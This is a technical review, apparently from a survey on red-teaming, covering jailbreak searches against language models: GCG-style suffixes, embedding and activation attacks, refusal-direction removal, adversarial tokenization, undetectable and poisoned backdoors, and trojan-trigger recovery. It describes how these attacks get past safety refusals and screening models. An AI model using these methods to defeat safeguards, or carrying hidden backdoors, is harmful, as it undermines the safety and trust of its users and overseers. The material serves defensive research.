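The Semantic Representation Attack (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*) broadens the objective further. Its goal is to maximise the total probability of all replies with a given harmful meaning. No program can list all of these replies, so in practice the attack uses a filter for refusal phrases and then a classifier to check whether a reply has that meaning. It succeeded on an average of 99.7% of requests across 26 open models.

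That result doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the attack also changes the moves. It uses no gradients and builds a prompt by adding one or more tokens at a time. In the basic version, it keeps a token only if the model gives it a probability above 1/*τ*, for a chosen *τ*. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most *τ* tokens qualify at each step. With *τ* = 50, the attack can build at most 50^20 (about 10^34) prompts of 20 tokens, compared with about 10^90 from the full vocabulary of 32,000. The attack accepts more replies than GCG but tries only fairly predictable prompts, so it would almost certainly never try the trojan's nonsense string.

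An objective can also lead a search to false successes. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) used a safety classifier to score the model's reply and calculated gradients back through the classifier and the model to the prompt. Because the classifier's input included both the prompt and the reply, the search sometimes found offensive prompts that triggered it even though the reply was harmless. This classifier labeled 71% of the 200 prompts as successes. The figure was 33% with a larger, separate classifier, and only 12% when that classifier was given the reply alone. When Wichers and colleagues withheld the prompt from the first classifier during the search, the reply-only figure rose to 57%.

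Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, gave GCG an objective based on activations. They used a refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had calculated in 2024 by taking a model's average activations on harmful requests and subtracting its average on harmless ones. If *r* is this direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the activation vector at some layer and token position, the loss is

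(*h* · *r*)²

which measures how much of *h* points along the refusal direction. One version of the search applies this loss at a single layer and position, and another averages it over all of them. The candidates are still suffixes. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B-Chat after 200 rounds.

| Method | Replies without a refusal phrase | Replies judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
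| Suffix, scripted reply | 76% | 0% |
| Suffix, refusal direction at one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Suffix, refusal direction at all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| No suffix, refusal direction removed from the activations | 98% | 62% |

The new objective reduced refusal phrases but produced hardly any harmful answers. Removing the direction from the activations did produce harmful answers, so the model could give them. The suffix searches were short, so their low success rates don't prove that no suffix works. Zou and colleagues reached 84% on the same model, though they measured success differently.

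Cakar and colleagues think the results suggest that refusal is spread across the model, because the version that covers all layers and positions removed the most refusal phrases. An earlier abstract, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reported that a single layer and position worked better and concluded the opposite. In the later experiment, the single-position version still produced slightly more harmful replies. These results are too unstable to show where in the model refusal happens.

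### Between tokens and activations

Some searches replace one-hot vectors with mixtures, such as 70% of one token and 30% of another. The embedding of a mixture is the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that should lower the loss, can move smoothly through these mixtures. But a mixture can't be entered as text, so the search eventually has to round each mixture to a real token.

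*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the loss rises sharply when the mixtures are rounded to single tokens. Its search therefore reduces the number of tokens in each mixture as it progresses. If the model still predicts *m* tokens of the script wrongly, each mixture can contain an average of about *e*^*m* tokens, which is about 20 when *m* = 3 but only one when *m* = 0. On Llama 2 7B-Chat, the method succeeded on 96.2% of 520 requests, compared with 53.8% for GCG, using slightly less computation. The rounded result is an ordinary suffix, so the mixtures change how the search moves but don't add to its reachable set.

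An embedding-space attack leaves out the rounding. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, put one or more free vectors after the request and repeatedly changed them by the rule

*e* ← *e* − *α* × sign(∇*L*(*e*))

Here *e* contains the free vectors, ∇*L*(*e*) is the gradient of the loss on a scripted reply, and *α* is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each number in *e* moves up or down by *α*. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far the vectors could move. When they attacked one request at a time, the model began to agree after an average of nine steps.

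An attack with 20 free vectors can reproduce any 20-token suffix by setting the vectors to those tokens' embeddings. It can therefore reach every input that a search over 20-token suffixes can, as well as inputs that no one can type.

Using more vectors can make an attack less successful. Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books, using the same set of vectors for all 55 questions in a quiz. An attack with one vector recovered 25.5% of the answers, while one with 20 vectors recovered 16.4%. The researchers think the larger attack fitted the scripted reply too closely, which made it worse at drawing out the answers.

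### Searching the activations

An activation-space search can change the vectors at later layers instead of the embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, describe this by splitting the model in two. The first part, *f*, turns a text *x* into activations at a chosen layer. The second part, *g*, turns the activations into an output. (This *g* is part of the model, unlike the map *g* from candidates to inputs.) The search adds a change *δ* between the two parts:

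*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The norm ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the change, usually as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bound *ε* is the largest size the tester allows.

The objective is again a separate choice. Casper and colleagues look for a *δ* that moves the output as far as possible from the correct one. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) look for one that makes a chosen harmful reply more likely. GCG also targets a chosen reply, but it changes tokens instead of activations.

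Both use projected gradient descent, which repeats two operations. First, the program takes a step that should lower the loss:

*δ* ← *δ* − *α*∇*L*(*δ*)

If the new *δ* is longer than *ε*, the program shrinks it to length *ε* without changing its direction, a step called projection. For example, if *ε* = 2, then *δ* = (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (1.2, 1.6). To move away from a correct output, the program adds the gradient term instead of subtracting it. Unlike GCG, the search needs no shortlist, because every *δ* of length at most *ε* is a valid candidate. It can still miss the best one, because the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current *δ*.

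Casper and colleagues also limit each changed activation to the range between the lowest and highest values in the current batch of examples, to reduce the risk of pushing the model into states unlike those in its normal operation.

The tester also chooses which layers and token positions to change. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and settled on fairly early ones in transformers, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from changing activations at several layers. In Llama 2 7B-Chat, they changed activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own bound, and only at the token positions of the prompt, not the reply. With a 50-token prompt and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, such a search can adjust 4 × 50 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers.

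### Steering vectors

Steering is a simpler case, in which the change is a fixed vector *v* multiplied by a strength *α*:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

The same vector works for every prompt, so testers don't need to search for a new *δ* each time. They often calculate the vector from examples by subtracting averages, as they do to find the refusal direction. They then only have to choose which layer to add it to and how strongly. With 32 layers and 20 strengths, there are 640 combinations for each vector, few enough to try them all.

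Cakar and colleagues recount that when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to a model's activations, it refused even harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. To stop refusals, they removed the direction:

*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*

This subtracts the part of *h* that points along *r*, so the size of the change depends on the prompt. It is the operation in the last row of the table.

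Steering covers only the directions that the tester's examples suggest, and the vector that makes the invented model fail at layer 15 may not resemble any of those directions. Projected gradient descent at that layer could find the vector without examples if the bound is large enough and the gradient leads to it.

### What an activation search can express

An activation-space search can reveal that a model can produce a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows a prompt for it. But the search returns an activation change, *δ*, rather than an input, so the tester doesn't learn which text would cause the behaviour, or whether any text would. Casper and colleagues accept this because they use these changes to train the model, not to find attack prompts.

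The search also can't alter computation before the first layer it changes. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in plain English, but its early layers don't recognise the same request in a cipher. A search that perturbs the plain request's activations at layer 15 never runs the cipher through those early layers. It might still find a *δ* that produces activations similar to the cipher's from layer 15 onward, but only if the difference fits within the bound and lies at positions the search can change.

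A norm bound of 2 is hard to interpret, unlike a limit of 20 tokens. Casper and colleagues point out that different activations vary by different amounts. If one usually varies by 0.1 and another by 10, a change of 1 is extreme for the first and minor for the second, yet it adds the same amount to the norm. They also tried a norm that adjusts for this and found no clear difference in results.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose their bounds by trying several values in each experiment. Too small a bound can exclude a real failure, while a large one can let the search force a harmful reply that no user could get. If a search finds nothing at a norm of 2, the tester can't infer from this what length or kind of prompt is safe.

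## What can be proved about which failures a search can reach

Whether a result from one kind of search carries over to another depends on how their reachable sets overlap. Some facts about this overlap follow from the definitions alone, and others from theorems about transformers and cryptography.

### Which sets contain which

Suppose a target accepts inputs up to some length, and testers drop the restrictions they usually impose, such as a fixed request or a 20-token suffix. The reachable sets then nest:

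templates ⊂ texts ⊂ token sequences ⊂ embedding sequences

A search over filled-in templates can try only texts that fit a template, and most texts don't. A search over token sequences can try the tokenized form of any text, as well as sequences that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, never produces. A search over embedding vectors can try the embeddings of any token sequence, as well as vectors that aren't the embedding of any token, which almost all vectors aren't. A search that can freely set every activation at some layer can also recreate whatever a sequence of embeddings would produce there.

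Suppose every input in set *A* is also in set *B*. If an input in *A* triggers a failure, then *B* also contains an input that triggers it. It follows that if no input in *B* triggers the failure, none in *A* does. Neither inference works in reverse, because an input in *B* that triggers the failure may lie outside *A*. A successful template attack therefore proves that some token sequence causes the failure, but a successful embedding-space attack doesn't prove that any text does.

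The nesting no longer holds under the usual restrictions, because a 20-token suffix is too short to contain a template's long persona prompt. The h4rm3l experiments also showed that a larger set doesn't guarantee better results.

### One text, many token sequences

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, which is easy to overlook because people usually treat a text and its tokens as the same thing. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin". The vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word.

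A text of *m* characters can be split into tokens in up to 2^(*m* − 1) ways, because each of the *m* − 1 gaps between characters may or may not be a token boundary. That is 2,048 ways for a 12-letter word and about 6 × 10^17 for a 60-character request. The actual number is lower because every token must be in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with length. The tokenizer always produces the same token sequence for a given text, so a search over texts never tries the others. A failure that requires one of those other sequences is therefore a structural miss for both template search and free-form search.

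Models understand non-standard tokenizations even though they were trained on standard ones. Geh and colleagues asked three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters 15 multiple-choice questions, using 128 random tokenizations at each distance from the standard one. Accuracy declined gradually with distance. When they repeated the test with a request for malware, the models tended to comply least with the standard tokenization.

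Geh and colleagues then built a search that changes only the token boundaries in a harmful request. In each round, it examines every token sequence within one small edit of the current one and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with a scripted, agreeable opening. This is GCG's objective with a different representation. They prove that such edits connect any two tokenizations of a text, so a series of edits can reach any tokenization of the request. The search can still get stuck at a sequence that no single edit improves.

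The table gives average scores on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A score of 0 means a refusal or a useless reply, and 1 means a full answer. The AutoDAN attack evolves text to put before and after the request.

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GCG suffix | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Non-standard tokenization | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
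| AutoDAN | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN with non-standard tokenization | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Changing the token boundaries worked far better than the other attacks on Llama 3, but not on Gemma 2. On OLMo 2 it nearly tripled AutoDAN's score. The same tokenizations also got more requests past Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts, although the search had not targeted it. Llama Guard missed 3% of the unchanged requests and 16% of the retokenized ones.

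Geh and colleagues think the attack works because safety training uses far less data than pretraining. They suggest that a model gains some grasp of other tokenizations in pretraining, but safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests only in the standard one. They have not tested this explanation by training a model differently.

Anyone who runs an open model can feed it token sequences directly. A service can block the attack by accepting only text, because its own tokenizer then sets the token boundaries. A service that accepts tokens could convert them to text and back, but this can lose information because different tokens sometimes stand for the same text, as 309,862 pairs do in Llama 3.

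Token-gradient search can end on a suffix whose tokens are not the standard split of their text. If the tester then sends the suffix as text, the tokenizer splits it differently, and the model receives an input that the search never scored. The 20 tokens of the invented model's trojan trigger might also not be a standard split. In that case, no typed message can contain the trigger, so free-form search can't find it.

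### From safe activations to safe inputs

Nesting also suggests a way to rule out failures without trying every prompt. Some triggers are easy to describe but practically impossible to write. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular very large number. Testers who can't factor the number can't write the prompt, but they might find activations that represent "a correct factorisation is present" and check how the model behaves with them. Alignment researchers call training against such stand-ins "relaxed adversarial training" because it relaxes the requirement for a real input.

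Let *a*(*x*) be the activations that input *x* produces at a chosen layer, and let *R* be the set of activations that the testers examine. The argument has three premises:

1. *R* contains *a*(*x*) for every input *x* that a user could send.
2. The model's behaviour depends on *x* only through *a*(*x*).
3. No activations in *R* cause the failure.

Therefore, no input causes the failure. If some input *x* did, its activations would be in *R* by premise 1 and would cause the failure by premise 2, which contradicts premise 3.

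Premise 2 holds for the next token as long as *a*(*x*) covers every token position. For it to hold for a whole reply, *a*(*x*) must also include the activations at the reply's positions, because each new token passes through the early layers and draws on the prompt's activations there. If a search changes only the prompt's positions at layer 16, new tokens still draw on the old prompt's activations in the early layers.

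Premise 3 requires a proof that covers every point in *R*, not just a search that came up empty.

Premise 1 is the weakest in practice. Activation-space searches examine small regions around the activations of particular prompts, and the activations of other prompts may fall outside all of these regions. Suppose two prompts produce activations that differ by only 0.1 in each of the 4,096 numbers at one position. The distance between them is 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, so a search limited to a distance of 2 from one prompt's activations would not reach the other's.

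If testers enlarge the regions until they contain every state a prompt can produce, *R* will also contain many states that no prompt produces. Experiments with free embedding vectors show that large enough changes can make a model output almost anything, so Premise 3 would be false for nearly every model, including safe ones. The argument works only if *R* closely matches the set of reachable activations, and nobody has a practical description of that set.

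Partial coverage gives a weaker guarantee. If premises 2 and 3 hold, the probability that a user's prompt causes the failure is at most the probability that its activations fall outside *R*. With 99.99% coverage, a billion prompts could still include up to 100,000 failures. Coverage measured on ordinary prompts is also weak evidence about attacks, because attackers look for unusual prompts. Latent adversarial training works with small regions like these, so its effect on unforeseen prompts has to be tested experimentally.

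### Do steered activations match any prompt?

The nesting also leaves room for the opposite problem, unrealizable failures. Mishra and colleagues proved three versions of their result on steering, for a vector added at every position:

- A random steering vector almost surely produces activations that match no prompt's.
- So does a vector that testers calculate in the usual way, from the averages over two sets of prompts. Each set needs at least two prompts, with some variety in their lengths and tokens.
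- If someone designs a vector to force a match at one position, the activations almost surely differ again at the next position.

"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random numbers that set the model's initial parameters.

The proof uses the squared distance between the steered activations and those of some other prompt. For a fixed pair of prompts, this distance is a function *g*(*θ*) of the model's parameters *θ*, and the activations match when *g*(*θ*) = 0. If the model's building blocks are smooth enough, *g* is a real-analytic function, a class that includes polynomials. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random *θ* has probability 0 of falling in. For instance, the polynomial *θ*² − 3*θ* + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2, and a random real number has probability 0 of being exactly 1 or 2.

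Finding one setting of the parameters where *g* is positive rules out "zero everywhere". Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by switching off most of the transformer, so that they can calculate its activations by hand. Each pair of prompts then has probability 0 of matching. Since there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, the probability that at least one pair matches is also 0. Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved that different prompts almost surely have different activations even after training, and Mishra and colleagues use this theorem to extend their result from freshly initialised models to trained ones.

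### Failed attempts to find a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activations match, and moves on to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, that takes at most 2.56 million trials, while trying every possible prompt would take about 10^102. SipIt recovered every original prompt from its ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt tested.

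This failure is informative because activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so trying every token in the vocabulary there covers all the possibilities. But the test assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original and lines up with it. When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it normally does without steering.

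Longer prompts included up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. In Llama, 32 or 64 examples were enough to get past many refusals. But adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones, and the closest match came with no examples. In the other two models, the distance barely changed. Examples and steering thus seem to suppress refusals through different internal states.

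The success rates in this experiment come from a filter for refusal phrases, which can count useless replies as successes. In one sample with 64 examples, the model was asked to write a hacking program but described a social media program to promote a secure network.

Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. Mishra and colleagues showed Llama the steered reply and told it to copy the text. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations at those positions still differed from the steered ones. They also optimised between 1 and 15 free vectors in front of the prompt, but these failed to reproduce the steered replies. That failure probably came from the particular search they used, because the theorems don't apply to free vectors and other embedding-space attacks easily make models produce chosen replies.

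### A missing match is not a missing failure

The theorems show that no prompt can produce the exact internal state that steering produces, but many other states usually cause the same failure. Suppose a model's state is a single number, and the model fails whenever that number is above 0.75. Prompts can produce only 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Steering produces 0.8314, which no prompt can match exactly, but the prompts that produce 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 cause the same failure.

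In a real model, the state is a list of thousands of numbers, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows only 128,000 choices for the most likely next token, so vast numbers of states lead to the same choice. A proof that no prompt causes a failure would therefore have to show that no prompt produces any of the states that cause it. Mishra and colleagues leave even the simpler question of near-matches to future work.

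The proof applies equally to a steering vector that makes a model more polite, even though an ordinary prompt can have the same effect. It therefore can't separate failures that users could trigger from those they couldn't. The theorems don't establish the claim in one of the paper's captions that steered behaviour "is not exhibited by any real prompt".

The proof also assumes that activations are exact real numbers, but a computer can round different states to the same values. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama with parameters rounded to 4 bits and still found no match, though the theorems don't cover this case.

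Their most useful result for testers is a comparison of attacks using 572 harmful requests. The models attacked include a version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone latent adversarial training. The text attack fixes the first word of the model's reply.

| Model | No attack | Simple text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Hardened Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The hardening blocked the text attack completely and barely affected steering. A tester who used only steering would rate the two models as almost equally vulnerable, which is fair if attackers can download the parameters. For a service that accepts only text, the steering result overstates the known risk. The text attack's 0% success rate doesn't rule out other jailbreaks, because it comes from one crude attack. These rates also depend on the refusal-phrase filter.

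### Failures that no feasible search can find

Steering can produce a failure that no known prompt triggers. With cryptography, by contrast, a failure can have triggering inputs that nobody can find without a secret key.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest trainer who supplies a classifier containing a hidden backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. With a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly.

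"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient program without the trainer's secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This holds even if the program can read all of the backdoored model's parameters. Seeing some triggering inputs doesn't help anyone without the key create new ones.

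The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, so the theorem does not rule out an exhaustive search that would take longer than the age of the universe.

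Any search that can present every input to the classifier has the triggering inputs in its reachable set, so failing to find them is a search miss. It is an extreme case because better moves or a better score can't make up for the missing key. Gradients don't help either, since the theorem covers every efficient method that uses the parameters.

The theorem concerns only inputs, so it doesn't apply to a search over activations. Such a search could change the loan classifier's activations until the output becomes "approve". But it could do the same to a classifier without a backdoor, so the result wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

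Someone who inspects the parameters might notice this backdoor without being able to trigger it, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the mechanism. Another theorem in the same paper covers backdoored models that no efficient program can tell from clean ones, even given the parameters and the training data. Its proof covers only two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer. For one kind, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. For the other, it assumes that finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random graph is hard on average. With these harder-to-detect backdoors, however, anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other input.

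Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors would limit safety testing. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no slight change to an input can fool. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored version from the original, even though the backdoored version can be fooled by a slight change to any input. No efficient test could then certify the original and reject the backdoored version.

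*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the undetectability result to networks trained by any method, provided that the trainer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation scrambles the network's description while preserving what it computes. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic tool. Most developers don't obfuscate their models this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to a typical open model.

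Draguns et al. (2024) built a backdoor into transformers by setting the weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, classifies the backdoor's claimed property as unelicitability, meaning that even a defender with full access to the model can't bring out the backdoor behaviour.

### Who could plant such a failure

All of these backdoors require control over training or over the finished weights. Kaneko examined a weaker attacker, who can only add training examples with chosen responses, and proved that this attacker can't get cryptographic protection. The model has to learn a rule for recognising triggers from the poisoned examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

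Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined the trigger. When the rule concerned only one secret position, the poisoned models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The poisoned models had partly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

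This theorem is of limited help to an attack search because it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers. The invented model's trojan is simple to learn from a handful of triggering prompts, but a search has to find the first one. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from eliciting a single trigger, and his theorem covers only reconstruction.

Another of his experiments measures how hard it is to get those examples. The backdoor fired only if *k* different strings were all present in the prompt. The defender used an existing gradient-based method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the poisoned model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as starting with correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The difficulty grew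 with the number of required strings, even though the triggers used no cryptography.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

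The theorem about finding inputs assumes only that some one-way function exists, so it would still hold if a particular cryptographic algorithm were broken. But if the designer of an actual backdoor used an algorithm that someone later breaks, a search that exploits the break might find the backdoor's triggers.

The undetectability theorem for one of the two simple networks depends directly on lattices, so Anthropic's lattice papers are the more relevant findings. They give new quantum algorithms for module lattices, which have a special structure. Ryan (2026), writing for the security company Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that they do not break lattice-based cryptography. Moreover, Goldwasser and colleagues base their theorem on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. None of the findings made public by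 5 December overturns either theorem.

### Protection without finding the trigger

Since searching can't find these backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues consider defences that don't require finding them. A client could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant an undetectable backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows roughly how much the backdoor changes an input. But a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

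Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any neural network, with little increase in size, so that it computes the same outputs but gradient descent does not change its parameters. A client who retrains such a network to remove a suspected backdoor ends up with the same network.

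## Experiments in which the right answer was known in advance

When a search finds nothing, either the model lacks the failure or the search missed it, and the tester can't tell which. To measure how often a search misses, researchers have to run it on models they know have the failure. The miss rate is the share of known failures the search doesn't find. Measuring false alarms takes models researchers know lack the failure, so that anything the search reports is a mistake.

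### Prompts found by brute force

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried to make models output toxic phrases by adding up to 30 tokens to a conversation. They used two token-gradient searches. ARCA swaps one token at a time, while GBDA adjusts probabilities over the vocabulary at each position. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a LLaMA model without safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic output. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna. The low rates on Vicuna could mean either that it resisted such attacks or that the searches were too weak to test it.

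Carlini and colleagues built tests that were certain to have a solution. They took a short passage from Wikipedia and placed different token strings in front of it, trying every string of a given length or, if there were too many, a random million. Most strings didn't change GPT-2's next token. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always continues with "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the next token is probably a closing bracket. They chose the rarest continuation as the target, and the attack had to find any of the roughly one in a million strings that produced it.

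ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. Every test had a solution that the search could have reached, so each failure means the search missed one. With ten times as many tokens to change, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%.

Suppose a tester believes there is a 50% chance that a model has a failure of this kind, and runs a search that finds 11.1% of such failures and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the failure exists falls only to 47%.

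Attacks using images worked much better than attacks using text. Carlini and colleagues attacked several models that accept images, including two built on Vicuna, and made them produce toxic output every time. These models convert an image into vectors in the same space as the token embeddings, so changing the pixels amounts to an embedding-space attack. A user can carry out this attack by uploading the image, which is not true of most embedding-space attacks.

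From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also work on safety-trained models. Embedding-space attacks can't establish this, but GCG, a text attack published the same year, confirmed it for Llama 2 7B-Chat.

### Forcing an output and recovering its trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 NeurIPS competition, gave a more direct comparison of ARCA, GBDA and GCG. The organisers trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to produce 100 harmful outputs, each in response to any of ten secret trigger sentences. In one example, an innocuous remark about investing makes the model write a damaging computer command. Competitors received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the rest.

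*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores. One measures how closely the model's output on the competitor's prompt matches the planted output. The other, called recall, compares each planted trigger with the most similar prompt the competitor submitted. Both use BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, and range from 0 to 1. The table shows results on the smaller model.

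| Method | Forcing the output | Recovering the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | not reported | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team could force almost any planted output but recovered the triggers about as poorly as random guessing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a random baseline of 0.14 for trigger recovery, only 0.027 below the best method. It also suggests, but does not test, that the gap between the scores for forcing outputs and recovering triggers grows with model size.

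The winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* how they improved GCG. The standard objective adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the desired output. The winners' version gives most weight to the least likely token, because one wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the desired one. Tuning the settings also cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. Both versions searched over the same kind of input, so the standard version's low score came mostly from failing to find inputs that were within its search space.

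The searches forced outputs without recovering the triggers because they look for whichever string makes the output most likely, and that usually isn't the planted trigger. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers, it stayed there for only about 33% of them. For the rest, it moved to a nearby string that made the output more likely. A larger search budget wouldn't have helped, because the score favoured those other strings. The team tried changing the score to favour planted triggers, without success.

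A model can have a huge number of unintended triggers. A 128,000-token vocabulary allows about 10^102 strings of 20 tokens, so if only one in 10^60 of them forced a given output, 10^42 strings would still do so. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in models with trojans, ordinary words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

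An unintended trigger is a real input, so it shows that a user could get the harmful output, but not what an attacker planted or whether anyone planted anything. Telling whether a model contains a trojan may be easier than finding its trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one round of TrojAI, a US government research programme, in which two teams' methods gave every trojaned language model a higher suspicion score than every clean one. The report warns that these methods assume a small, consistent trigger.

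### Trigger recovery in 2026

For *ToxScreen*, the largest recent test, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted trojans in about 800 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some models stop refusing harmful requests, others label harmful messages as safe, and others turn negative. For every configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. The tester knows which behaviour to look for and can read the parameters, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

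Three gradient-based searches, including GCG, found general-purpose jailbreak suffixes but never recovered a planted trigger. The GCG runs were small, with five-token suffixes and at most 300 rounds, but results from the Trojan Detection Challenge suggest that more computation would mainly have produced better jailbreaks.

A much simpler method did better. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts, then ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and trojan, and in the top three in 17. Some of the other combinations were poor tests because the model had not reliably learned the trojan. Sentiment steering, for instance, worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7B model and 8% in the 70B model.

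This result shows that the score can often pick the trigger out of a list, but not that a search would have put it there, because Hughes and colleagues added the trigger themselves. They also tested every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. For a one-token trigger, this is a minor limitation, since a tester could try a whole vocabulary of 128,000 tokens on 150 prompts with 19 million runs, but for a two-token trigger there would be 16 billion candidates.

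The ranking also fails when many tokens produce the behaviour. In a Llama 3.1 8B model with a refusal trojan, the median token other than the trigger got harmful answers 53% of the time. In a Qwen3 4B model, the refusal trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues separated most jailbreak tokens from planted triggers with a second score, based on the gradient of the model's refusal signal with respect to its parameters. This score measures how strongly that gradient responds to changes in the input. Planted triggers usually reduced the score sharply, while most jailbreak tokens didn't. The candidate tokens were the same, so the improvement came entirely from the new score.

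Other triggers can't be expressed by a token list. One trojan makes the model hostile whenever the conversation concerns a particular public figure, with no fixed word as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues call it invisible to token-level search, though a free-form search could find it by chance by asking about that person. The 2026 paper *CSO-LLM* couldn't test an older method, PICCOLO, on the trigger "mb" because PICCOLO's token list didn't include it.

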